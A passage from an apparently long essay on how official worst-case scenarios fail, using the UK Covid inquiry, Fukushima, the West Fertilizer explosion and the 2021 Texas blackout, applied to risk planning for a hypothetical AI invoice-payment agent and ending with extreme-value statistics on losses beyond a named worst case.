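The comparison somewhat understates how deadly Covid-19 could have been, because lockdowns and vaccines held its death toll down, whereas the influenza figure assumed no countermeasures. A better comparison starts from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report*, which states that all four governments in the UK knew early in 2020 that up to 80% of the population might be infected in the reasonable worst case. If 1% of those people had died, a rate chosen here only for illustration, there would have been about 540,000 deaths, which is still below 750,000. On either comparison, the existing worst case was large enough.

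The British scenario's main weakness was that it described the wrong kind of event. Britain had stockpiled antiviral drugs for influenza and arranged in advance to buy vaccine. Neither would do much against a new coronavirus, at least at first, so the country needed ways to slow the spread without medicines, such as mass testing, contact tracing and isolation. Hallett points out that the health service already used these measures routinely for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases. Nobody had prepared to expand them, because in the official scenarios such outbreaks stayed small.

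The scenario also led officials to ask how to cope with mass deaths when they should have asked how to prevent them. The 2011 pandemic strategy, still in force in 2020, said it would almost certainly be impossible to stop a new virus from spreading. It aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. The 2016 risk assessment gave local planners the same range, and the text published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry adds that anything nearer to 750,000 would need national support. Being prepared therefore meant having enough capacity to deal with the dead and the very ill.

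Hancock told the inquiry that this was "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic", and that the mistake was worse than planning for the wrong virus. He had inherited the strategy and been responsible for it for a year and a half before Covid-19 arrived, so he had an obvious reason to blame it. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he "half" agreed. Whitty accepted that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but thought it sensible to have a plan in case everything else failed.

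In 2013, Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, warned the prime minister that departments used the risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies and clean up afterwards, but inconsistently to prevent them. He raised the matter twice more in 2014 and told the inquiry that he had begun "to sound like a broken record".

A company can repeat this error even when it gets the size of its worst case right. Suppose the invoice agent's owner replaces the $20,000 scenario with the loss of the full $5 million, then buys more insurance and arranges a bank loan. These measures help after the money is gone, but they wouldn't lead anyone to ask why the agent can make 250 payments at the cap without a person looking at them.

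### The five flaws and the recommendation

Hallett identified five flaws in the British approach to risk assessment. It relied too much on one scenario, and it concentrated on the effects of a disease at the expense of preventing its spread. It took too little account of how one emergency leads to others, and it neglected long-term risks and the people most vulnerable to them. The assessment was also too weakly connected to the plans and capabilities that were supposed to follow from it.

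The third flaw includes damage done by the response itself. The risk assessments had not examined what a lockdown would do, and a government board later noted that lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020. Sir Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, had warned in July 2019 that the method didn't capture connections between risks well enough. Emergency measures for an AI agent can do damage too. Freezing the invoice agent's account stops a thief but also every payment to suppliers, so somebody should work out beforehand how many days the company could tolerate that.

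The claims about SARS show the fifth flaw most clearly. From 2008 to 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for the disease. The inquiry asked for the plan and received only two interim ones that individual health agencies had written for themselves, one for SARS and one for a related disease, MERS. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. If a worst case depends on a safeguard, as the invoice agent's depends on the cap, someone needs to confirm that the safeguard exists.

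She recommends a new way of assessing risks that no longer depends on one reasonable worst case for each. It should cover "a wider range of scenarios representative of the different risks", including the range within each kind of risk. It should also consider prevention, analyse how risks combine, assess long-term risks, estimate the effects on vulnerable people and take account of what the country can do.

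Hallett also wanted officials to give less weight to likelihood, arguing that they should plan for unlikely events too. The Royal Academy of Engineering had advised the government in 2021 that likelihood was often too hard to assess to be used for setting priorities. Events in early 2020 partly support this view. Lord Sedwill, then the most senior civil servant, told the inquiry that the government had been slow to act because it concentrated on how likely the worst case was and gave too little thought to what was likely to happen, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

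A deployer could follow this advice when setting an agent's permissions, but not when choosing an insurance limit.

### Whether the method or its application was to blame

There is a good case that officials simply applied the method badly. The rules allowed the health department to add a third scenario for a coronavirus pandemic. SARS and MERS had both appeared within a decade or so, which put such a pandemic well above the likelihood threshold for inclusion. Several witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejected this, although she accepted that experts throughout the West had considered influenza the greatest danger.

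A better scenario would not have been enough either. By early 2020, ministers had one that described the actual disease and its potential scale. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the governments still failed to act with urgency, and it called February 2020 "a lost month".

On the other hand, the method made the gap in the assessment easy to miss. Because the rules discouraged scenarios with similar consequences, a second pandemic scenario would have seemed redundant. An influenza pandemic and a coronavirus pandemic both fill hospitals and kill large numbers of people. The important differences were in how to prevent the deaths, which the rules didn't cover. Leaving countermeasures out of the influenza figures had a similar effect. John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases, told the inquiry that this omission helped explain why officials thought so little about prevention.

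Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 to 2020 ran the Cabinet Office unit in charge of the assessment, defended the approach. She told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything, that the aim was to build capabilities that people could adapt quickly, and that her unit lacked the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. Her point about capacity is fair, and most companies have far fewer people to spare than the Cabinet Office. But adaptable capabilities help only if they include the ones the next emergency needs. The 2011 strategy said that officials could adapt it to a disease such as SARS, but they virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 came.

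The method seems mostly responsible for the missing scenario, and its users for failing to prepare for prevention and for acting slowly. It is harder to say how much difference more scenarios would have made. Hallett says they "should result in more sophisticated planning", which is plausible, but the inquiry had no comparable case of officials using several. In 2009, a plan that nominally covered many outcomes still proved difficult to adapt to a mild one, which gives some reason for doubt. Another scenario would probably have helped only if it had led someone to find out whether Britain could test and trace on a large scale.

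### What the government has changed

Officials began to revise the assessment before the inquiry reported. The 2022 edition included more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases. Hallett welcomed them but called the improvements "a work in progress".

In January 2025, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on a single reasonable worst case. It reported that departments already had to generate several scenarios when they assessed a risk, and that the assessment listed versions of a risk separately if they needed significantly different plans. It promised to make these variations more prominent and to state more clearly what each scenario assumed about countermeasures. But it kept a "plausible yet challenging" worst case as the benchmark for building general emergency capabilities, so it accepted Hallett's recommendation only in part. Departments may consider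 many scenarios, but the benchmark will still have the most influence on what they build.

In 2023, officials added an analysis of linked risks to the internal assessment. The reply also defines these as risks that can cause one another, make one another more likely, or do much more damage if they happen together. The eight linked scenarios in the 2026 register probably follow this definition. The government also promised to pilot, by 2026, a way of assessing risks by how prepared the country is instead of by how likely they are.

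The inquiry returned to the subject in its second report, in November 2025. The first of the report's ten lessons, as reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), is that planners must anticipate multiple scenarios before and during an emergency. Doing so during an emergency matters because the difficulty in 2009 was in moving to a different scenario once the first had become outdated.

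UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (HSRA), published in June 2026, has separate scenarios for an influenza pandemic and a coronavirus pandemic, which fills the gap that Covid-19 exposed. The older scenario for a new disease also needed a note like the one the HSRA includes with its bird flu scenario, which has 2,000 cases and 500 deaths. The note states that the scenario describes an outbreak that health workers bring under control, and it refers readers to the pandemic scenario in case they don't.

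The coronavirus scenario is surprisingly mild. It assumes 100,000 deaths in the first year and a vaccine that takes about three months to develop and start rolling out. Britain's official count of Covid-19 deaths passed 100,000 in January 2021, about a year after the first confirmed cases, and vaccinations had begun there only the month before. So the agency's worst plausible coronavirus pandemic is no worse than the one that has already happened, and it assumes a much faster vaccine. Officials have corrected the kind of event they describe, but the scenario gives little help to a planner who wants to know how bad the next one could be.

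In July 2026, the UK Government (2026) reported on its wider resilience plan. The government still sets out one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. It acknowledges that its pandemic scenario "had been based on influenza" and says its approach now includes all five routes of transmission: respiratory, contact, food and water, blood and sex, and carriers such as mosquitoes. The earlier reply to Hallett had promised a response plan for each route, starting with respiratory diseases.

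Planning by route of transmission is an improvement on planning by named disease. Measures against airborne viruses will be of some use whichever one arrives, and a planner can list the routes without predicting the next pathogen. A deployer could similarly list the ways control of an agent can fail, such as stolen credentials, a false instruction in an email or a mistyped setting, without guessing the exact incident.

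However, of the transmission routes that UKHSA's assessment covers, only the respiratory route has scenarios on the scale of a pandemic. UKHSA acknowledges that this may skew its results toward respiratory risks, and that later editions may add other kinds of pandemic. For now, it rates emerging diseases such as Ebola and Zika as having a minor or limited impact, partly because it expects early detection and a quick response to contain them. The classified assessment may go further, but the published one is close to what officials assumed in 2019, when they expected a pandemic to be influenza and outbreaks of other new diseases to stay small.

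## Other official worst cases and the disasters that exceeded them

British officials let each department judge what is plausible. Other authorities have set firmer limits, based on what experts consider credible, a formula, or what has happened before. Japan's nuclear industry, American chemical regulators and the Texas power grid each relied on one of these, and each had a disaster that its worst case did not cover. American environmental officials, by contrast, required a worst case from 1978 without setting a limit, and withdrew the requirement in 1986 because they thought it encouraged speculation.

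We can't learn how often official worst cases fail by studying disasters, because nobody holds an inquiry when a sea wall is high enough. Disasters do help us understand how a cut-off goes wrong and who already knew a larger loss was possible.

### Fukushima and the credible earthquake

Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand a specified set of accidents and natural hazards, called its design basis. The plant may survive something worse, but the design doesn't guarantee it. The choice of design basis therefore affects decisions such as how high to build the sea wall and where to put the emergency generators.

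*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how engineers usually chose these hazards in the 1960s and 1970s. They took the largest earthquake on record in the region, increased it, and assumed it would strike at the closest point to the plant. They increased it because a few centuries of records probably don't include the largest possible earthquake.

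For the first two reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, the designers relied mainly on the historical record and left out the increase. They set the design tsunami at 3.1 metres, the height that waves from the 1960 Chile earthquake had reached at a port in the same prefecture. Nobody had records of a tsunami at the site or of earthquakes directly offshore, and the designers treated this lack of data as support for the low figure.

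The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised the estimate. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for calculating tsunami heights, and TEPCO reports that this gave a design tsunami of 5.4 to 6.1 metres. By 2009 TEPCO was using a figure of 6.1 metres and had raised the motors of some cooling pumps. But the method assumed that no earthquake on the stretch of the Japan Trench off Fukushima would cause a tsunami, whereas the government's earthquake research body had said in 2002 that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench.

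Between 2007 and 2009, TEPCO applied that assumption to a model of a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast. It calculated a tsunami of about 15 metres, which would flood the main buildings. The company and the nuclear regulator decided the question needed more study, and TEPCO and other utilities asked the engineering society to review the models. The review was still under way in March 2011. In the meantime, TEPCO took no extra precautions, and the regulator didn't tell it to take any.

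On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck. The first wave to reach the plant was 4 to 5 metres high, and the sea walls, built for 5.5 metres, kept it out. A wave of 14 to 15 metres arrived about ten minutes later.

The assumption that led to the Fukushima disaster was about where large earthquakes could happen, rather than how large they could be. Japanese scientists had not considered a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, but TEPCO's trial calculation had produced a tsunami of about the same height from a magnitude 8.3 earthquake, which releases less than a tenth of the energy. Scientists already expected earthquakes of roughly that size along the Japan Trench.

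In TEPCO's defence, the 15-metre figure came from one disputed model, and a company can't rebuild its sea wall for every new modelling assumption. But while it waited, it could have taken cheaper steps, such as moving generators to higher ground or putting them in watertight rooms. It could also have included the figure in its safety case as a possibility whose likelihood was unsettled. NAIIC, the commission that Japan's parliament appointed to investigate, was much harsher. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen.

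#### One wave, many failures

Besides the height of the wave, the problem at Fukushima Daiichi was that the flood disabled equipment in three layers of protection at once, a textbook common-cause failure. Nuclear plants use several independent layers, an approach called defence in depth, so that if one fails the next will cope. There, the first layer was equipment for reliable normal operation, the second was equipment for correcting abnormal conditions, and the third was the safety systems for accidents.

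The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators. The earthquake had cut the power lines to the site, and the water then knocked out 12 of the generators, either directly or by flooding the pumps and switchgear they needed. Five of the six reactors lost all AC power. The plant's design allowed for a blackout of eight hours, but at two of the reactors it lasted more than 14 days. The fuel melted in three reactors, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people.

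The IAEA found that nobody had considered that several reactors at one site could be in crisis at once. TEPCO had installed cables so that one reactor could borrow power from another, but only within pairs. The surviving generator belonged to reactor 6, so the only other reactor it could power was reactor 5. A company with a dozen AI agents can make the same mistake if it plans for each agent's emergency on the assumption that the staff who would respond won't be busy with another agent.

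The shaking also exceeded the design figures, by a large amount at five of the reactors, but the inspectors found no sign of notable damage to safety equipment. Japanese engineers had built in generous margins against earthquakes but not against floods. Both of the plant's official worst cases turned out to be too small that day, but only the flood led to disaster. This suggests that a margin can matter more than getting the worst case exactly right. The invoice agent's $20,000 scenario would do much less harm if the company kept $100,000 in the account instead of up to $5 million, and refilled it only after someone had checked the payments.

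### The chemical in the plan and the chemical that exploded

In 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Risk Management Program rule, which required companies holding large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to analyse what an accident could do to their neighbours. The analysis had to include a worst-case release, and the rule left companies little discretion in defining it. A company had to use the largest quantity it kept in any one vessel or pipe. If the chemical was a toxic gas, the company had to assume that all of it escaped within ten minutes, in still weather that would let the cloud linger. The company could count on passive barriers such as walls, but not on alarms, pumps or a quick response by staff.

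This formula has advantages over asking for the "worst plausible" case. A manager can't choose a mild scenario to save trouble, two companies with the same tank will report roughly the same worst case, and nobody has to estimate a probability. But the formula applied only to chemicals on the EPA's list.

West Fertilizer, a small distributor in the town of West, Texas, came under the rule because it stored ammonia. It also stored ammonium nitrate, a solid fertiliser that can explode in a fire but was not on the list. According to the preliminary findings of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, the company's analysis considered only an ammonia leak.

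On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out in the wooden warehouse where the company stored ammonium nitrate in wooden bins. About 30 tons of it exploded some 20 minutes after the fire brigade learned of the fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016) reports 15 deaths and more than 260 injuries. Most of the dead were volunteer firefighters, and nobody had told them about the explosion hazard.

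The ammonia scenario may have been adequate for an ammonia release. A scenario with twice as much gas would not have helped the firefighters, just as a larger influenza scenario would have done little to help Britain in 2020.

In 2012 the company had reported to the county's emergency planning committee that it held up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, nine times the amount that exploded. The Board found no indication that the report led anyone to plan for an emergency. The company didn't send the committee the chemical's safety data sheet, which would have described its hazards, and the law didn't automatically require it to.

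Regulators also had chances to close the gap. In the late 1990s OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, considered adding ammonium nitrate to its own similar list, but it shelved the idea in 2001. In 2002 the Board published a study of 167 accidents with reactive chemicals, including a 1994 explosion at an ammonium nitrate manufacturer, and recommended that both agencies extend their rules to reactive hazards. Neither had done so by 2013. Even the fire codes, which West Fertilizer did not have to follow, required sprinklers only for stores of more than 2,500 tons.

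A formula like the EPA's would suit an AI agent quite well, because it gives the reachable loss without anyone having to argue about what is realistic. For the invoice agent, the equivalent of the largest quantity in one vessel is a full account, so the formula gives $5 million. But it would also share the EPA formula's weakness of covering only what is on the company's list of things that can go missing. If that list contains only money, the formula will leave out an altered contract or a leak of suppliers' bank details, however pessimistic its assumptions about the account. Someone has to draw up the list from what the agent can reach, and check it again whenever the agent gets a new tool.

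### Texas and the winters on record

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the power grid for most of the state. Before each winter it compares the electricity customers might want with what power plants are likely to supply. Its extreme case for the winter of 2020–21 drew on past events. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021) compares that extreme case with what followed. It is a joint report by staff of FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the grid.

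| | ERCOT's extreme case | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 67,208 MW | 76,819 MW (estimate without power cuts) |
| Power plant capacity out of action | 13,953 MW | 34,000 MW (average over two days) |
| Result | 1,352 MW to spare | Power cuts for millions of people |

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the power cuts, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Across Texas and two neighbouring grids, operators deliberately disconnected 23,418 MW of demand, the largest controlled power cut in American history.

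ERCOT's demand figure was not a careless one. It was higher than any winter peak that Texas had seen, and the true figure exceeded it by only 14%. The outages were nearly two and a half times what ERCOT had allowed for. Of the combined overshoot of about 30,000 MW, roughly two-thirds came from power plants that failed and one-third from extra demand. (This is only a rough split, because the demand figure is for a single peak and the outage figure is an average.)

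Past outages were a poor guide partly because ERCOT looked back only three winters. It estimated typical outages from weekday mornings in those winters, which left out February 2011, when a freeze had forced operators in Texas to cut off customers. Looking back further would have helped, but probably not enough, because unplanned outages across the whole affected region were more than four times as large in 2021 as in 2011, the previous record.

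#### The sum that nobody did

ERCOT published several scenarios, but none combined extreme demand, extreme outages and very low wind. One combined extreme demand with extreme outages and left 1,352 MW to spare. Another combined extreme demand with typical outages, and a third covered very low wind, which would remove 5,279 MW of the wind power that ERCOT was counting on. FERC and NERC calculated in a footnote that losing that much wind power in the first scenario would leave a shortage of 3,927 MW.

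The real shortage was far larger, so this combination would still have been too mild. But it would have shown, using only numbers already in ERCOT's assessment, that the grid could run out of power. Anyone who writes several scenarios for an AI agent can check for the same gap by asking what would happen if the pessimistic assumptions in all of them held at once.

As with the swine flu scenario, whether such a combination is too far-fetched depends on whether its parts share a cause. By definition, ERCOT's extreme demand figure had a 10% chance of being too low, and its outage figure, the 95th percentile, had a 5% chance. If these are chances per winter and are independent, demand and outages will both exceed their extreme figures in one winter out of 200. But severe cold makes people turn up their heating and also freezes power plants. If the worst outages happened only in winters with extreme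 demand, the chance would be one in 20. ERCOT did not intend its assessment to predict how likely any scenario was, so readers had no way to tell which chance was closer to the truth.

The failures also made one another worse. Cold weather reduced natural gas production, and many power plants run on gas. Operators cut off customers to save the grid, but some of those customers were gas facilities that supplied gas-fired plants, so the cutoffs worsened the emergency.

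ERCOT's neighbour MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, did combine its pessimistic assumptions. It assumed high demand together with the worst outages of the previous five years and projected a shortage of 5,591 MW. But having a better scenario was not enough, as in Britain in early 2020. MISO still concluded that it would probably have enough power for the demand it expected, though it recognised that a winter like the one in the scenario could be difficult.

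Many power plants also failed in conditions they were supposed to survive. Of the generating units that went down, 81% did so at temperatures warmer than their stated design minimum. This was partly because of wind and freezing rain, which a design temperature doesn't account for. ERCOT's planners could hardly have discovered this from the stated limits. Similarly, a deployer can hardly know whether the cap on the invoice agent's payments works until somebody tries to send a payment above it.

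### The worst case without a cut-off

The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, requires American federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before they go ahead with a major project that could do significant harm. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, wrote binding rules for these statements. One rule covered cases where an agency couldn't find out something important about the harm a project might do, or could find out only at exorbitant cost. If the agency wanted to proceed anyway, it had to include "a worst case analysis" in the statement and indicate how likely that case was.

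As written, this rule was better than any of the others because it applied specifically where knowledge was lacking and required a probability as well as a scenario. But it set no limit on how bad the scenario should be.

CEQ described the complaints in the Federal Register (1985) when it proposed to change the rule. Many commenters pointed out that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another variable. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risks, wrote that the requirement had no link to the disciplines that deal with uncertainty. He found it unsurprising that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

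CEQ's main example was a 1984 court case about spraying herbicides on federal forests. The court ordered the Bureau of Land Management to write a worst case that assumed the herbicides caused cancer. The Bureau objected that this would be guesswork, since it knew of no credible evidence that they caused cancer at any dose.

In 1983 CEQ proposed keeping the rule but requiring a worst case only for harms above an initial threshold of probability. It withdrew the proposal after critics replied that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely disasters, which the rule was meant to cover. In its final decision, in the Federal Register (1986), CEQ dropped the requirement altogether, saying that worst-case analysis could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

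CEQ gave little evidence that impact statements had descended into speculation. It described one contested case in some detail but did not count how many others there were. Some commenters argued that no court had ever demanded a worst case without any scientific support. Others suspected that agencies disliked the rule because they didn't want to admit what their projects could do. Most of the 184 comments on the proposal favoured a change, but that is also weak evidence, because 81 came from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups.

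The objection about adding variables is still a good one. In a risk workshop, one person may suggest that an attacker hijacks the invoice agent, another puts the attack on a public holiday, and a third has the bank's phone lines fail too. Requiring a stated probability should limit this, because each unrelated condition makes the scenario less likely. The 1978 rule did require a probability and still ran into trouble, probably because it applied only when information was missing, so agencies had to estimate probabilities in the cases where they had the least information.

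An agent's access limits much of what it can do, so a deployer can set the worst case for the account at all the money the agent can reach, including refills. The Bureau of Land Management had no such natural limit for the harm a herbicide might do.

#### The replacement and what became of it

The 1986 rule replaced the worst-case analysis with four steps. An agency that couldn't get important information about "reasonably foreseeable" harm had to state that the information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the harm using generally accepted scientific methods. CEQ defined reasonably foreseeable harm to include "impacts which have catastrophic consequences, even if their probability of occurrence is low". The analysis needed "credible scientific evidence", could not be based on "pure conjecture", and had to stay within "the rule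 of reason", a test courts use to keep such duties within common sense.

The first two steps are a form of censoring, but the new rule was weaker than the old one in that it did not require agencies to state how probable each harm was. Several people had asked CEQ for this requirement. It declined, but encouraged agencies to state probabilities when the data were fairly reliable. It also rejected a suggestion to replace the worst case with a "spectrum of events", because it thought that how wide a range an agency considers should depend on the evidence.

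A demand for credible evidence can exclude hazards that nobody has studied, as can the older British rule on missing evidence. Such a demand would probably not have excluded TEPCO's calculation of a 15-metre tsunami, because that calculation used a government body's model.

After the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its requirement for a worst-case analysis, a federal appeals court still demanded one in a dispute over a ski resort in a national forest. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in 1989, when it upheld the withdrawal in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*.

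Neither version is in force today as a government-wide rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had told CEQ to issue binding regulations. CEQ concluded that it could not bind other agencies without that order, and in February 2025 it removed all of its regulations under the Act. The removal became final on 8 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The Act still requires impact statements, but agencies now write them under their own procedures, which determine whether they must discuss unlikely catastrophes. In 2025 the Supreme Court also told lower courts to give agencies' reasonable conclusions "substantial deference".

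### How each worst case failed, and what the reviewers wanted

A worst case can be too small, describe the wrong kind of event, or allow for only one event at a time. The three disasters fall into these categories as follows.

| Worst case | What set the cut-off | Too small | Wrong kind | One event at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi | What experts thought credible | Yes | No | Yes |
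| Worst-case release at West Fertilizer | A formula for listed chemicals | No | Yes | No |
| ERCOT's extreme winter | Past winters | Yes | No | Yes |

The environmental rule doesn't fit any of these columns, because its fault was having no cut-off. The classification of ERCOT is also slightly unfair, because ERCOT did combine two pessimistic assumptions. But it left out a third, and it treated power plant failures as more or less independent when the same cold was freezing all the plants.

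In all three disasters, somebody already had figures that implied a larger loss than the official worst case. TEPCO had its calculation of about 15 metres, the county had a form reporting 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, and ERCOT had numbers that added up to a shortage. They could have recorded that a larger loss was possible without better forecasting, but they needed a document with a place for it and someone with a reason to act on it.

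The IAEA recommends that plant operators stop relying mainly on historical data, reassess hazards regularly, and make the necessary changes without waiting for the next study. It also wants them to consider hazards that strike together or in sequence, and what these would do to several reactors at once. The agency left the design basis in place, but asked for cooling systems that keep working beyond it and for staff to practise severe accidents with the equipment they would really use. In 2013, Japan's new nuclear regulator brought in rules to prevent a single cause from disabling every safety function. A deployer could likewise keep a modest scenario for everyday planning and also rehearse what to do when the payment cap fails.

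After the West explosion, the Chemical Safety Board called on OSHA and the EPA to strengthen their rules on fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, as Occupational Health & Safety's *West Report Calls for OSHA, EPA Regulatory Changes* (2016) reports. The Board's lead investigator, Johnnie Banks, said that firefighters' training materials had not properly explained that the chemical could explode in a fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Explosion and Fire* (2016) lists 19 recommendations, all still open at that point. The Board's 2002 proposal to cover reactive hazards as a class was better, because a list that only gains each chemical after it explodes can still omit other dangerous ones.

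In Texas, FERC and NERC made recommendations about seasonal planning, but much of their advice concerned the power plants themselves. They wanted owners to equip existing plants, and design new ones, for the extreme temperatures, wind and freezing rain on record at each site. If a plant froze, its owner should find the cause and fix it, on similar equipment too, before the next winter. Staff should be trained every year. Owners should also tell grid operators what share of a plant's capacity they can rely on in a cold spell, given its fuel contracts and machinery. A deployer could ask whoever maintains an agent's safeguards for a similar figure, such as how often a weekend alert reaches someone.

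Power companies had resisted improvements like these after 2011 because they didn't know who would pay for them. FERC and NERC cite analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who valued the electricity that customers went without in 2021 at $4.3 billion. If such a freeze comes once in ten years, spending up to $430 million a year to prevent the outages is worthwhile, even before counting the deaths or the damage to property. FERC and NERC therefore recommended that owners have a way to recover the cost. Rich Glick, who chaired FERC at the time, pointed out that an inquiry had also followed the 2011 freeze and that "those recommendations were not acted on".

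## How much expected loss lies beyond the worst case named

ERCOT's extreme figure for power plant outages was a percentile, which doesn't show how far real outages might exceed it. An agent's worst case has the same limitation when a deployer defines it by a probability. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very rare and very large events, offers a way to estimate the losses beyond that point. The calculation needs only school algebra, but it depends on how heavy the tail is, which is hard to know.

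### Value at risk and expected shortfall

A worst case with a probability attached is a quantile, a loss that only a stated share of outcomes exceed. In the invoice agent's made-up table, 3% of years bring a loss above $20,000, so $20,000 is the 97% quantile of the yearly loss. Banks and insurers call this figure the value at risk. Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, describe it as finance's benchmark for the previous 20 years. Practitioners used to calculate it from a bell curve and multiply it by three, partly to allow for errors in the model.

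Expected shortfall is the average loss in cases where the loss exceeds a given cut-off. For the invoice agent, losses exceed $20,000 in 3% of years, and the average loss in those years is $520,000, which is 26 times the worst case the manager named.

If the loss in the last row of the table were $50 million instead of $5 million, the expected shortfall would rise to about $3.5 million. The value at risk would still be $20,000, because it is a quantile, which depends on how many outcomes lie beyond the cut-off and not on how bad they are.

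A second standard complaint about value at risk concerns adding risks together. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a sensible measure should have, and calls a measure with all four "coherent". One is that the measure for two risks together should never exceed the sum of their separate measures. Value at risk can break this rule. Suppose a company runs two independent agents, each with a 0.8% chance a year of losing $1 million and otherwise losing nothing. Each agent's 99% value at risk is zero, because 99.2% of its years bring no loss. But the chance that at least one of them loses $1 million is about 1.6%, so the pair's value at risk is $1 million. A risk committee that assessed each agent separately and added the results would wrongly put it at zero. The average loss in the worst 1% of years doesn't have this problem, since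 it is $800,000 for each agent and about $1 million for the pair.

Artzner and colleagues proved that every coherent risk measure comes from a set of scenarios. Each scenario assigns probabilities to all the possible outcomes, which gives an expected loss, and the measure is the largest of these expected losses. A set whose only scenario gives one false $20,000 invoice a probability of 1 technically qualifies, but the resulting measure is useless because no other loss can affect it.

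### Why large losses tend to follow the same law

To calculate an expected shortfall, the deployer needs to know something about losses larger than any it has seen. The Society of Actuaries acknowledges in an exam study note that there is little data on very large losses, but teaches that extreme-value theory can still describe the far tail of most distributions.

The theory relies on a regularity rather like the one behind the bell curve. Averages of many independent quantities tend toward a bell curve even when the quantities themselves look nothing like one. Something similar happens to extremes. Choose a high threshold, throw away every loss below it, and record by how much each remaining loss exceeds it. As the threshold rises, the distribution of these excesses usually gets closer and closer to one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the smaller losses looked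 like. Statisticians proved this in the mid-1970s, and the result is known as the Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem. In the notation that Charpentier and Flachaire use, the chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds it by more than *y* dollars is

(1 + *y*/*s*)^(−α)

where *s* sets the scale in dollars and α is the tail index. A lower tail index means a heavier tail. (Many textbooks use 1/α instead, so there a higher number means a heavier tail.)

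Many kinds of loss end up with the same formula because any shape the excesses settle into must keep its form when the threshold rises further. *Extremes and regular variation* (2020) notes that only the generalised Pareto family has this stability, so any tail that settles down must settle into that family.

*The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method* (Embrechts, Frey and McNeil, 2005) divides the family into three branches by the sign of 1/α. If 1/α is positive, the tail is heavy and follows the formula above. If it is zero, the tail is exponential, so each additional $1,000 of loss divides the chance of a loss at least that large by the same factor. If it is negative, there is a maximum loss.

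In the heavy case, if *s* equals the threshold *u*, the formula reduces to the ordinary Pareto law, and a loss above *u* has a (*u*/*x*)^α chance of being larger than *x*. Doubling *x* then always divides that chance by 2^α, which is 8 for a tail index of 3, 2.8 for 1.5 and 2.1 for 1.1.

### The same worst case with three different tails

Suppose every incident involving an agent costs at least $1,000, losses follow a Pareto law with exponent α, and the deployer names the loss exceeded by 1 in 100 incidents as its worst case. That loss, *x*, satisfies (1,000/*x*)^α = 1/100, so *x* = 1,000 × 100^(1/α).

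If the tail index α is more than 1, the average of all losses above a cut-off is α/(α−1) times the cut-off. Using the $1,000 minimum as the cut-off gives the average loss over all incidents.

| | Tail index 3 | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over all incidents | $1,500 | $3,000 | $11,000 |
| Named worst case (1 in 100) | $4,600 | $21,500 | $65,800 |
| Average loss when an incident exceeds it | $7,000 | $64,600 | $724,000 |
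| That average as a multiple of the worst case | 1.5 | 3 | 11 |
| Share of expected loss from incidents beyond it | 5% | 22% | 66% |

All three deployers followed the same rule and did the arithmetic correctly, but the first has described nearly all of its expected loss, while the third has left out two-thirds. When an incident exceeds the third deployer's worst case, the average loss is 11 times that worst case. If an insurance policy paid the part of each loss up to the named worst case and the deployer bore the rest, the first deployer (tail index 3) would still bear about 2% of its expected loss, the second (1.5) about 14% and the third (1.1) about 60%.

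If a deployer chooses a more extreme worst case, the losses beyond it will still exceed it by the same factor on average. With a tail index of 1.5, the 1-in-1,000 incident is a loss of $100,000, and the average loss beyond it is $300,000. The 1-in-10,000 incident is a loss of $464,000, and the average loss beyond it is about $1.4 million. The multiple is 3 in both cases because the α/(α−1) formula doesn't depend on where the cut-off is.

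Raising the cut-off reduces the share of expected loss beyond it, but the share falls slowly when the tail is heavy. To get it down to 5%, a deployer whose losses have a tail index of 3 can stop at about the 1-in-90 incident. With an index of 1.5, the cut-off has to be the 1-in-8,000 incident, and with 1.1, the 1-in-200-trillion incident.

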